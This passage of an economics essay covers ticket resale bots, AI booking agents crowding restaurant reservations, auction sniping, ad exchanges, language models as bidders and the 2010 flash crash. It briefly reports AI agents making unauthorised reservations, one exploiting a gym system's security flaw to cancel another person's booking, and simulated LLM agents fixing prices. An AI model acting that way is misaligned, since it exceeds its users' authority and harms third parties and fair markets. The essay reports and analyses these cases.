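| Left for the fans | $5,333 | $3,000 |
| Left for resellers after their costs | $0 | $200 |

Resale moves tickets to the fans who value them most, which adds $4,667 in value. But the software and accounts cost $6,800, so fans and resellers together end up $2,133 worse off. The promoter gets $5,000 either way.

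Leslie and Sorensen (2014), in *Resale and Rent-Seeking*, estimated these two effects by matching original sales and resale records for a sample of rock concerts in 2004 and building a model of how buyers behave. In the model, fans and brokers decide how hard to try for tickets, knowing that they can resell them. Resale raised the value of the allocation by about 5% on average, but the extra effort people put into getting tickets and the cost of reselling them cancelled about a third of that gain.

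This is a much better result for resale than the one in the table, mainly because resellers in the example take every ticket, while in the actual sales they handled a small share. The data also come from a time when bots were less common. Cheaper automation could push the outcome either way, since each attempt costs less but more people make one.

Shearer rejects the efficiency argument altogether. Someone who pays $300 may be richer than a fan who stops at $100, but no more eager to go. Leslie and Sorensen's method can't separate wealth from desire, because it measures how much people want a ticket by what they would pay. Shearer adds that high prices normally encourage producers to supply more, which doesn't happen when a broker collects the markup. That seems right, although a band can also see resale prices and may add a second night because of them.

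### Sneakers

A limited sneaker release has the same structure, with a fixed price, a fixed number of pairs and an active resale market. The profit on each pair can be small. Hunt (2021), in Bloomberg Businessweek's *Sneakerheads Have Turned Jordans and Yeezys Into a Bona Fide Asset Class*, described a young reseller who used bots to buy $132,000 worth of one Yeezy model and made $20,000 reselling them. He made about 15 cents per dollar spent, compared with $1.40 in the ticket example.

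At margins like that, reselling is hardly worth the time unless a reseller buys hundreds of pairs, so bots are useful for buying in volume as well as for buying quickly. A reseller needs many accounts, addresses and payment cards because sellers usually allow one pair per customer. Some brands now choose buyers by lottery.

A company can count only the bot entries it identifies. If it blocks 90 bot accounts and misses 10, its figures will show a 100% success rate. A seller's claims about its own defences are therefore weak evidence, and resale volume is a useful check on them. If the defences are working, fewer new pairs should appear on resale sites in the first week.

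### Restaurant tables in 2026

Bots were hoarding restaurant reservations before personal agents existed. The Star reported owners' complaints in *Restaurant owners are fed up with reservation-hoarding bots* (2023), three years before Muse. Barmann (2026) points out in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts* that many more people now have an agent that can watch a booking site day and night and take any table that comes free.

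Reservations suit these agents unusually well. Most cost nothing to make, so an agent often doesn't need the payment approval that slows it down at a shop's checkout. Tables also open up unpredictably, when somebody cancels, and software can keep checking for them while its user sleeps.

The clearest case involves 4 Charles Prime Rib, a small and very popular restaurant in Manhattan. In August the booking platform Resy banned an entrepreneur whose agent had looked for a table there "hundreds of times every hour of the day", according to a CNN report quoted in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* (Jackson, 2026). *AI開始替消費者搶餐廳訂位* (曾, 2026) gives the peak rate as about 200 requests an hour and describes the penalty as a temporary suspension. That article promotes a booking service for restaurants, but its figure fits CNN's description. The rate equals one check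 every 18 seconds, which a determined person could keep up for ten minutes but not for a whole day, when it would take 4,800 checks.

*AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Resy has banned bots outright, after agents that can refresh a page thousands of times swarmed its restaurants. Sources at the company said it had banned several accounts for using bots to book tables at 4 Charles.

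The ban doesn't extend to all software. Through an arrangement with ChatGPT, Resy lets diners pick a time and confirm a reservation in the chat. Anthropic's *Resy* describes a similar connector for Claude that checks live availability and books tables. Resy's rival OpenTable is a partner of Muse. So the platforms accept agents that use a route they control, where they can presumably see who is making requests and slow them down.

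Ticket companies have been making similar arrangements. Chambers (2026), in *Machine shall talk to machine*, lists the resale site StubHub's launches in ChatGPT and Claude, SeatGeek's in ChatGPT, and a partnership between Ticketmaster and Google's Gemini, all between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of these help people find events but leave the purchase to the ticket site, so they don't yet involve agents competing to buy tickets.

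### What people counted and what they suspect

Request rates and banned accounts can be counted, but much of the other evidence about restaurants consists of people's impressions. Barmann tried to book a table at Julius' Castle in San Francisco at noon, the moment reservations opened. Every slot he chose was gone by the time he clicked, and a month of tables disappeared in about 90 seconds. He found it hard to believe that only people were involved. Diners had the same suspicion the week before, when a pizza pop-up at another San Francisco restaurant sold out within seconds.

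They may be right, but a fast sell-out is poor evidence of bots. If a restaurant releases 1,200 tables at noon (40 a night for 30 nights) and 3,000 people are waiting, the tables could easily all go in 90 seconds without any software. The platform's log would help settle it by showing, for example, how many accounts made a request within the first second and how many had been checking all night.

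Restaurant owners see more than diners do, but they also have trouble telling who made a booking. Barmann reports that Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the Golden Steer in New York, told Grub Street that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and the most likely to contain mistakes, such as a table for five booked for a party of two. The claim comes without cancellation or error rates. Staff may also notice agents mainly when something goes wrong, because an agent's successful booking may look like anyone else's. That would make agents seem less reliable than they are.

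There is some direct evidence that agents make mistakes. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) reports that Instinct made reservations that users had not authorised and left one of them with a $200 no-show fee. News Radio KOTA's *AI agent hacks gym system to move up waitlist* (2026) describes an agent that used a security flaw to cancel someone else's booking and move its user up a gym's waiting list. A forecast that considers only speed would miss competition through cancelling other people's bookings.

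Agents could also cause cancellations without making a mistake. If holding a table is free, an agent serving its user well might book three restaurants for Saturday and cancel two of them that afternoon. If 100 diners used such agents, restaurants would receive 300 bookings but only 100 parties. The agents would be hoarding tables as resellers do, but to keep their users' options open rather than for resale.

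A cancellation fee should discourage this, but agents and chatbots also make fees easier to contest, and a $25 fee does little for a restaurant if it has to spend an hour defending it. Barmann reports that some New York diners respond to a fee with several pages of legal-sounding argument and a demand for a refund. אדלסון (2026) reports the same kind of letter in *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם* and says that restaurateurs have begun using AI to reply.

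### The British reaction to Muse

Muse became available in Britain on 24 November 2026. Within days, restaurateurs there were complaining about automated phone and online enquiries, according to a Guardian report summarised in Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026).

Dave Strauss, co-owner of Bouchon Racine in London, answers his restaurant's phone himself. Faisal reports that Strauss recently took a call from a very human-sounding voice. He asked whether it was a bot, it said yes, and he told it never to call again. Jeremy King, who owns several London restaurants, said he was going "more analogue" and that diners would find it much easier to get a prime table by phoning.

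Many accounts link these calls to Muse because of the timing. *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch* (Kowalski, 2026) notes that nobody has confirmed Muse was the caller. Business Quarter adds that no comprehensive figures exist for the disruption across the industry. The British reports establish only that some well-known owners dislike these calls and that at least one of those owners has received one.

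The telephone may also be a weaker defence than King hopes. A line can take only one call at a time, which stops an agent from checking every 18 seconds but also means that very few agents can block it. Kowalski reports that Meta's help page lists a limit of 20 Muse calls per user per day. If each call lasts two minutes, one user's full allowance takes up 40 minutes of staff time, and three agents asking about the same Saturday could keep other callers out during the busiest part of the afternoon.

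Several other London restaurants have introduced minimum spends or large non-refundable deposits, partly to deter bots and resale sites, Famurewa writes in *how the minimum spend trend is squeezing the spirit out of restaurants*. A deposit that comes off the bill makes unused reservations expensive without raising the price of dinner, so it discourages hoarding but leaves the prize for a genuine diner as large as before. It might also bring back the pause for approval, since the agent now has to pay something. A minimum spend reduces the prize for anyone who would have ordered less, because it raises the price of their evening.

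### 400,000 requests for 40 tables

Suppose 2,000 people want a table at the same restaurant on a night when it has 40. Each has an agent that checks 200 times an hour, the rate reported in the Resy case. Together the agents send 400,000 requests an hour, or about 111 a second, but the restaurant still seats only 40 parties.

Two thousand agents could plausibly try to book the same restaurant. Gazetteer SF's *the internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026) reports that millions of people already use personal agents. With two million users, one in a thousand would have to want that restaurant.

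When somebody cancels, the table goes to the next agent to check. If the checks arrive at random times, each agent's chance of getting the table equals its share of all the checks, which here is one in 2,000. A person who refreshes the page by hand once a minute has a chance of about one in 6,700. An agent that doubles its rate from 200 to 400 checks an hour nearly doubles its user's chance, to about one in 1,000. If every agent does the same, the chance returns to one in 2,000, and the site has to handle 800,000 requests an hour.

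Unlike the ticket resellers, who had to cover their own costs, a diner with a flat-rate subscription pays nothing for another check and has no reason to stop. If each check costs the agent company and the booking site a combined tenth of a cent in computing, 400,000 checks an hour cost $9,600 a day. If a table is worth $50 to each party that gets one, the 40 tables are worth $2,000 in total. The checking can therefore cost more than the tables are worth, because the two companies pay for it and the diners don't.

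Agent companies have a reason to limit checking, since they pay part of the bill. Jackson suggests that so much checking would probably require a premium subscription. The platform could also avoid most of it by drawing lots among everyone who had asked for that night, which would take only 2,000 requests.

### Resale bots and personal agents compared

The two cases below use the same 40 tables to compare the two kinds of harm. In the first, five resellers each check 10,000 times an hour, take every table and sell the reservations for $100. In the second, the 2,000 personal agents compete only with one another.

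| | Five resale bots | 2,000 personal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Requests an hour | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| Extra cost to diners | $4,000 | None |
| Who gets a table | People who will pay $100 for one | 40 agent users, more or less at random |
| Why tables may stay empty | Reservations that nobody buys | Spare bookings and mistakes |

The resellers are clearly worse for diners as a group, because they take $4,000 that neither the restaurant nor its customers keep. The personal agents are worse for the booking site, because they create eight times as much traffic. There is almost no difference between the two for somebody with neither an agent nor $100 to spare.

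Personal agents also lack the one benefit that Leslie and Sorensen found in resale, which is that it moves tickets to people who value them more. A diner who has looked forward to an anniversary dinner for months has the same chance of getting a table as one who asked on a whim, as long as their agents check equally often. A premium plan that allows more frequent checks would improve subscribers' odds, and the money would go to the agent's maker.

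The size of the shortage also matters less to personal agents than to resellers. A reseller ignores a restaurant where a reservation would fetch $5, because the accounts and the risk of unsold tables cost more than that. An agent will watch the same restaurant because its user likes the food. It will do the same for a Friday haircut or a place in a swimming class, where nobody has ever run a resale business. Tickets and sneakers offer enough profit to attract professional resellers, so a forecast based only on those markets would miss most of the others where many agents are likely to compete.

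## Auctions with deadlines: eBay bidding and company purchasing

Many eBay bidders wait until the final minute, and some companies sell bots that bid a few seconds before the close, even though an auction should remove most of the reason to hurry. In the earlier example, Alice beat Bob at $61 and would have paid the same whichever day she bid. *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings* (2026) still describes late bidding as a result of eBay's visible prices and fixed closing times. Whether AI agents will also bid late depends on why people do it.

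### Why a bidder might wait

Some bidders ignore the proxy system and raise their bid a little each time someone outbids them. Suppose Bob does this, and is willing to pay $60 but starts by entering $30. If Alice enters $80 on Monday, Bob keeps raising his bid until he reaches $60, and Alice wins at $61, gaining $19. If she instead enters $80 five seconds before the close, Bob has no time to respond, and she wins at $31, gaining $49.

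Waiting is risky because Alice may forget or her bid may arrive too late. If it arrives in time with probability q, she gains $49 × q on average, which is more than the $19 she gains by bidding early whenever q is above 39%. Bob can protect himself by entering his full $60 on Monday. Alice then pays $61 no matter when she bids, so she has no reason to risk waiting.

Bids can also give away information. Suppose an antiques dealer recognises a vase as valuable. Other bidders who know the dealer's username will take an early bid as a sign that the vase is genuine, and will bid more. A bid in the last few seconds leaves them no time to react.

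A third possible reason for bidding late is tacit restraint, in which rivals hold back without agreeing to. Suppose Alice and Bob would each pay $80 for an item with an opening price of $1, and a last-second bid has an 80% chance of arriving. If both enter $80 on Monday, the price goes to $80 and neither gains anything. If both wait until the last second, there is a 16% chance that only Alice's bid arrives, in which case she pays $1 and gains $79. Bob has the same chance, so each can expect to gain about $12.64. If Alice bids early instead, Bob responds at once and neither gains anything. When both wait, the seller's expected revenue falls from $80 to about $51.50, and 4% of the time neither bid arrives and the item doesn't sell.

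Amazon, which also ran auctions around 2000, had a rule called automatic extension that weakens all three reasons. If someone bid in the last ten minutes, the auction continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid. Under this rule, Bob always has time to respond to Alice, and other collectors have time to follow the dealer.

### eBay, Amazon and a laboratory

*Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (Roth and Ockenfels, 2002) compared 240 eBay auctions with 240 Amazon auctions, all of which ended between October 1999 and January 2000. Half of each site's auctions were for computers and half were for antiques. An expert's bid reveals more about the value of an antique than about the value of a new computer monitor, because anyone can look up the monitor's shop price.

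On eBay, the last bid came within five minutes of the deadline in 40% of the computer auctions and 59% of the antiques auctions. On Amazon, the figure was about 3% for both, even though Roth and Ockenfels measured each bid against the deadline in force before that bid extended it. Bids arrived in the final minute in 89 of the 240 eBay auctions but in only one of the Amazon auctions.

Bidders with more past transactions tended to bid later on eBay and, less clearly, earlier on Amazon. Procrastination should affect both sites alike, so it would not explain this pattern. The difference in bid timing between antiques and computers also appeared only on eBay, which is what we would expect if dealers were hiding what they knew.

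Roth and Ockenfels also sent questions to 368 people who had bid in the last minute on eBay, and a fifth replied. Of those, 91% said they had planned to bid late, mostly to avoid a bidding war or keep the price down. The median respondent estimated that one in ten of their planned late bids failed because something else came up, and another one in ten because the auction closed first. Bots were more reliable. eSnipe, a service that placed last-second bids for its users, reported that 4.5% of these bids failed to get through in September 2000.

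But buyers and sellers had chosen their own site, and eBay had about ten times as many computer listings. Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, removed those differences by randomly assigning people to ending rules. In each auction, two bidders competed for an imaginary item. Each had a private value for it between $6 and $10, and the winner received that value in cash, minus the price.

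Each auction began with an early stage, which lasted until neither bidder wanted to go higher. In the late stage that followed, each could make one more bid. With a fixed deadline, the auction then ended. In one version of this format, a fifth of late bids got lost, and in the other they all arrived. With automatic extension, a late bid that arrived reopened the early stage.

In the first auction, about 40% of bidders bid late under every rule. By the eighteenth, they had learned to behave very differently:

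| Ending rule | Late bids that arrive | Bidders who bid late, 18th auction | Price before the late stage, as a share of the final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic extension | 80% | about 10% | over 90% |
| Fixed deadline | 80% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Fixed deadline | 100% | about 80% | under 50% |

The ending rule was therefore enough to change when people bid. The last column shows that a fixed deadline also makes the visible price a poor guide to the final price.

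The two fixed-deadline versions also help to separate the reasons for waiting. Tacit restraint benefits bidders only if some late bids get lost, so it should disappear when every late bid arrives. But late bidding increased in that version, which suggests that people were mainly taking advantage of rivals who raised their bids step by step. Bidders were not waiting to hide information, because knowing one bidder's value gave no information about the other's.

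### Less wasteful than a speed race

In London's stock market, a lead of five microseconds could decide who got the whole prize. On eBay, if Alice and Bob both bid in the last five seconds, the higher bid wins, regardless of which arrives first. If Alice can bid too late for Bob to respond but early enough for her bid to count, which takes only an alarm clock or a cheap bot, a faster connection gains her nothing.

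Most of what she gains also comes from the seller. When she pays $31 instead of $61, the seller loses the $30 she saves, so no value is wasted. A last-second bid wastes value when it makes the wrong person win. If Bob has bid $30 but would pay up to $90, he would outbid an early bid of $80. When that bid arrives at the last second, he has no time to respond, and the item goes to someone who values it $10 less than he does.

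In laboratory auctions with a fixed deadline, once bidders had experience, the bidder who valued the item more won 98% of the time when all late bids arrived and 88% when a fifth of them were lost. Lost bids therefore caused most of the cases in which the item went to the bidder who valued it less, and such cases should be rarer with software that rarely misses the deadline.

The benefit to the bidder can be small too. For *Sniping and Squatting in Auction Markets*, Ely and Hossain (2006) bid on newly released DVDs on eBay, early in some auctions and late in others. Bidding late earned them only slightly more. Buyers can easily find another copy of a new DVD, so the gain might be larger for a rare item.

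The auction site may lose more from last-second bids. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2015) found in *Is Sniping A Problem For Online Auction Markets?* that new eBay bidders who lost to a last-second bid were 4% to 18% less likely to return. If 500 of 1,000 such bidders would otherwise have returned, the site loses 20 to 90 of them.

AI agents could make late bidding pointless by entering their users' true maximums at the start. If they raise their bids step by step instead, they will react faster than people do. An agent that responds within two seconds can answer a bid placed ten seconds before the close, so its rivals would have to wait until the last two seconds. The resulting race would be limited, because when two agents both bid in those two seconds, the higher bid still wins.

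### Advertising exchanges: fast enough is enough

Companies already use software to bid against one another every time someone opens a web page with space for an ad. The site sends a description of the space, and often of the reader, to an advertising exchange. The exchange forwards it as a bid request to programs acting for many advertisers. Each program works out what the space is worth to its client and replies with a bid, and the winner's ad appears as the page loads.

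OpenRTB, the online ad industry's common message format, lets an exchange set a time limit for bids, which includes the time messages spend travelling. The limit is often around 100 milliseconds. At that limit, a reply that takes 20 milliseconds has no advantage over one that takes 90, but one that takes 110 arrives too late to count. Bidders therefore pay to meet the limit, for example by renting servers near the exchange, but have little reason to pay for more speed. They also have no reason to wait until the last millisecond, because they don't see one another's bids.

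Many sites offer the same ad space through several exchanges at once, hoping for a better price. A bidder's software may therefore receive four requests for one space and spend computing time on each. If sites offer 200,000 spaces a second, each through four exchanges, the bidder faces 800,000 requests a second. Bidders cap the number of requests per second that an exchange may send them, at the risk of missing spaces they would have wanted. Sellers flood buyers with requests here for the same reason that buyers' agents flood sellers of restaurant tables, which is that sending an extra request takes very little computing.

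Selling through several exchanges also created a problem for the second-price auction. Suppose two exchanges each hold one for the same space:

- On exchange A, the bids are $5 and $2, so A offers the site $2.
- On exchange B, the bids are $3.50 and $3, so B offers the site $3.

The site accepts the $3 from exchange B, although an advertiser on exchange A had bid $5. If both exchanges use first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, A offers $5 and wins. This was one reason exchanges switched to first-price auctions. Google's exchange switched in 2019, after several rivals.

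In a first-price auction, bidding one's true value no longer makes sense, because a bidder who wins at that price gains nothing. Suppose an ad space is worth $5 to an advertiser, and bids of $2, $3 and $4 would win 30%, 60% and 80% of the time. The expected gains are 30% of $3, 60% of $2 and 80% of $1, or $0.90, $1.20 and $0.80. The advertiser should bid $3, but can only know this by predicting what others will bid. Bidders therefore have more reason to spend on data and forecasting than on extra speed.

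### Freight and supplier negotiation

Freight uses both kinds of rule. A company shipping a load often asks several carriers or brokers for a price, and software increasingly provides the quotes. C.H. Robinson, a large American freight broker, said in 2025 that its AI agents had produced more than a million price quotes. That shows how easy quoting has become, but not whether customers pay less. Customers can collect several quotes before choosing, so a broker that answers in one minute doesn't automatically beat one that takes five.

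When delivery jobs go to whoever accepts first, drivers can end up competing on speed, even for small payments. Soper (2020) reported in Bloomberg's *Amazon Drivers Are Hanging Smartphones in Trees to Get More Work* that drivers near Chicago hung phones in trees outside delivery stations and Whole Foods shops, where the phones could receive job offers a split second before phones further away. The drivers also used software that constantly checked for new offers. The jobs paid perhaps $15 each.

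The best-known case of automated purchasing is a negotiation rather than an auction. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek et al., 2022, Harvard Business Review) describes a trial in which a chatbot from the company Pactum negotiated with 89 of Walmart Canada's suppliers. It reached agreement with 64% of them and saved 1.5% on average. Walmart had too many suppliers to negotiate properly with all of them, so for many the realistic alternative was no negotiation. The chatbot also predated ChatGPT, and it negotiated with people.

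### Language models as bidders

At least one experiment with language models has varied the ending rule. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play all three bidders in an eBay-style auction with ten bidding periods. The bidders acted simultaneously in the last period, so none could respond to another. The instructions explained the rules without recommending a strategy.

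The eventual winner made the decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed deadline, but in only 2 of 30 with automatic extension. A fixed deadline therefore led the model to bid late more often, as it does with people.

That gives some support to using the eBay record to forecast what AI agents will do, but the result comes from only 60 auctions with one fairly old model. GPT-4o's training data probably also included a good deal of advice about bidding on eBay. A field test there would be difficult, since eBay bans purchasing agents that place orders without human review.

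Software can arrive at the same behaviour without learning it from text. Duffy and Ünver (2007), in *Internet Auctions with Artificial Adaptive Agents*, simulated simple bidders whose strategies evolved over repeated auctions, and showed that either late or early bidding could emerge.

Language models have been less reliable at deciding how much to bid. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) found that GPT-4o used much the same strategy whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid, bidding on average between 82% and 88% of what the item was worth to it. In second-price auctions for items worth up to $49, Gemma 3, an open model from Google, bid $5.30 too little on average. When the price rose in steps and the model only had to decide whether to stay in, the average shortfall was $0.30.

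Newer models mostly bid correctly, with some odd exceptions. In the same study, GPT-5 bid its true value. Claude Sonnet 5 did too under the standard description of the rules, but its average error rose to $8.70 when Zhu and colleagues reworded the description without changing the rules. In many of those cases, it had correctly solved a first-price auction instead of the auction it was in. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) shows that results can differ greatly between models. In 30 trials of the same auction, the winning bid equalled the bidder's true value every time with Llama 4 Scout and only once with the smaller Llama 3.1.

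First-price auctions require more calculation. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave six small models a list of possible bids and the estimated chance of winning with each, as in the $5 advertising example. In auctions based on eBay prices, when the models had to answer after 768 tokens of reasoning (roughly a page of text), their wrong answers cost them 7% to 17% of what a simple calculator would have earned. They often wrote down figures that favoured the right bid and then chose a higher one.

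When allowed up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, the five models tested recovered 91% to 100% of the calculator's advantage over answering without reasoning. Owners could also give their models a calculator. Even a page of reasoning takes far longer than an advertising exchange allows for a bid, so a language model is better suited to setting a campaign's bids in advance than to answering individual requests.

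Models have more trouble when nobody knows what the item is worth. Suppose several companies bid for a storage unit with unknown contents. The winner will probably be whoever most overestimated their value, which economists call the winner's curse. Shah and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini bid almost perfectly when each bidder knew its own value, but made substantial errors when the item was worth the same uncertain amount to everyone. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* also reports systematic errors by ChatGPT and DeepSeek in auctions of this kind.

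Some evidence suggests that models can jointly limit competition, though only in favourable conditions. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents gradually lowered their bids together over ten rounds, but they had been instructed to try. A forum post, *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, reports apparently serious anti-competitive conduct in 19% to 75% of simulated auction games, depending on the model. Those agents could message one another, and another language model judged their conduct. Neither experiment shows that agents will limit competition without such instructions or a way to communicate.

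### What to expect from purchasing agents

Suppose a manufacturer that needs 10,000 steel brackets invites suppliers' AI agents to undercut one another until noon on Friday, and everyone can see the lowest price so far. The agents will probably save their best offers until just before noon. Automatically extending the deadline after each late bid would make them bid earlier. This prediction has the strongest support, from field data and a controlled experiment on people and a small experiment on GPT-4o. Prices rose in those auctions, but the reasons for waiting are the same when prices fall.

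Some purchasing software already offers automatic extension. The buyer should also set a minimum step, or the agents may keep the auction open with trivially lower bids. Lowering the price from $100,000 to $90,000 takes 1,000 bids in steps of $10, but only 11 in steps of 1%.

Speed should matter little if the buyer waits for all the bids, as advertising exchanges do, and then takes the cheapest, but it will matter a great deal if the buyer takes the first acceptable quote, as the phones in the trees suggest. Even if the official rules don't favour early offers, the buyer's agent could cause a race by favouring the first one it receives.

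Companies will probably request far more quotes. Suppose 1,000 manufacturers each want one contract and there are 200 suppliers. If each manufacturer asks five suppliers, the average supplier prepares 25 quotes and wins five contracts. If agents make asking so easy that every manufacturer asks all 200, each supplier prepares 1,000 quotes and still wins five contracts on average. Suppliers might then limit how many requests they answer, or price their quotes less carefully. This prediction extrapolates from advertising, and there are no comparable counts for company purchasing.

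Bidding errors could be more expensive. If all the suppliers face the same uncertain cost of steel, the agent that underestimates it most is likely to win, and its owner may lose money or fail to deliver. The experiments on uncertain values support this concern, although they used simplified auctions and the newest models may do better. Before a real sale, a buyer can test whether agents still bid sensibly when the rules are reworded.

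Tacit restraint is the most speculative risk. It is more plausible when the same few suppliers compete every week, because an agent that holds back can see whether the others do the same. It is unclear which side would benefit if both used AI to negotiate. Walmart's 1.5% saving came from software bargaining with people, and a supplier with an equally good agent might win some of it back.

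## Checking for runaway reactions: flash crashes and pricing loops

The size of the prize limits most of the waste described so far, because resellers and trading firms stop spending once there is nothing left to gain. That limit doesn't apply when programs set their prices or orders in response to one another, and a small change can then grow with each response.

### The $23.7 million book

In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking $1.7 million and $2.2 million for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies cost about $35. Eisen watched the prices for several days and worked out the sellers' pricing rules. Once a day, the first seller set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and the second then set its price at 1.270589 times the first's.

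Each rule makes some sense by itself. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than its only rival. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if anyone ordered one, so it had to charge more than the first seller did.

Together, the two rules multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in every round. At that rate, a book that starts at $100 passes $1,000 in the tenth round and $1 million in the 39th, and reaches about $23.4 million after 52 rounds. The actual price peaked at $23,698,655.93. The first seller then cut its price to $106.23, apparently because somebody had noticed.

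The price rises if the product of the two multipliers is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. If each seller had undercut the other by 1%, the product would have been about 0.98 and the price would have halved every 35 rounds.

Including an outside value with enough weight can stop the loop, but the price may still settle far too high. Suppose the second seller had averaged its usual formula with a normal price of $100, giving weight w to the formula and 1 − w to the $100. Its price would settle only if 1.268 × w were less than 1. With equal weights, it would settle at about $137. With three-quarters of the weight on the formula, it would settle at about $514, roughly five times the normal price, and with four-fifths it would grow forever.

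### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The most famous runaway in a financial market began in the Chicago futures contract on the S&P 500 that Budish and colleagues had compared with a New York fund. Traders call this contract the E-mini, and each one was then worth a little over $50,000. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises their account, which gives most of this timeline:

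| Eastern time | Events in the E-mini |
|---|---|
| 2:30 | Share prices are already down about 2.5% on worries about European debt. Standing orders to buy have shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion. |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts selling 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion. |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | Fast traders, long-term buyers and arbitrageurs buy them. The fast traders accumulate about 3,300 contracts. |
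| 2:41 to 2:44 | The fast traders sell about 2,000 of those, and the price falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The fast traders trade 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | Only $58 million of buy orders remain. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price starts to recover. |
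| 2:51 | The fund company stops selling. |

The arbitrageurs bought the futures while selling the New York fund or the shares in the index. They profited from the gap between the two prices, and their selling spread the fall in prices from Chicago to New York.

The fund company's program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule is normally cautious because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But fast traders who pass the same contracts back and forth also add to the volume. If their trading raises it from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the program sells 3,600 instead of 900, even though no new buyers have arrived.

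This feedback has a multiplier too. Suppose fast traders resell each contract k times before someone keeps it. Each contract the program sells adds 1 + k to the trading total, so the program sells another 0.09 × (1 + k) contracts a minute later. With four resales, the multiplier is 0.45 and the extra sales shrink every minute. With eleven, it is 1.08 and sales grow every minute until the program runs out of contracts.

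The fast traders could absorb little of the selling. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined every E-mini trade over four days, covering more than 15,000 accounts. Among the accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions, the 16 most active never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the slower ones never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought.

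Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the fast traders' holdings moved with the price, second by second, just as they had on the three previous days. Their software had not malfunctioned. A test on a calm day would have shown the same behaviour without revealing the danger, which came from how much other people were trying to sell.

By the end of the decline, hardly anyone was buying. Duffy (2010), then chairman of the exchange's owner, CME Group, told the US Senate that the price fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. Several traders had sold a total of just 1,100 contracts. The exchange's software was designed to pause trading if the next set of trades would move the price by more than six points. According to a speech published by CME Group, the market reopened slightly higher and rose more than 40 points, nearly 4%, in three minutes.

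A separate crisis in individual shares began around the time of the pause. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading after a large price move. Their staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong or they had missed some terrible news. Meanwhile, sell orders reached placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to trade at. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 within about four minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

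### The dispute over the cause

The joint report attributed the crash mainly to the large sale in a nervous market. CME Group (2010) objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's trading and less than 9% of trading during the sale. That comparison has the same flaw as the program's rule, since it counts a contract again each time fast traders pass it on. Until the pause, long-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts net, including about 35,000 from the fund company, and long-term buyers bought 50,000. Without the fund company's sales, and if everyone else had acted the same way, long-term buyers would have bought slightly more than long-term sellers sold.

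The exchange still has a point. After the pause, the program sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts in roughly six minutes while the price was rising. It was selling about 6,700 a minute, compared with 2,700 before the pause, so the sale couldn't have caused a crash without the shortage of buyers.

In 2015 the US government blamed a second seller, Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. Sarao practised spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes how his program worked. It placed four to six very large sell orders slightly above the best price and moved them within about half a second whenever the price changed, so they hardly ever traded. Other programs that measured the balance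 of buy and sell orders would predict heavy selling.

On 6 May these orders made up 20% to 29% of all visible offers to sell, Hedgeweek reports. Sarao admitted manipulating the price on at least 12 days, including that one, according to the CFTC (2016). This doesn't establish that he caused the crash. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* (2015) quotes the CFTC's head of enforcement as claiming only that Sarao was significantly responsible for an order imbalance that was one of the conditions for the crash.

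Even that may be too strong. The court found that the price fell on average by a little over one tick, or about 0.02%, while the program was running, whereas the crash was a fall of about 5%. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) examined several days of complete order books and found almost no relationship between orders that far from the best price and later price changes. Sarao also switched the program off at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. His false orders might have scared off some buyers by then, and nobody can rule that out without knowing what data the buyers' programs used.

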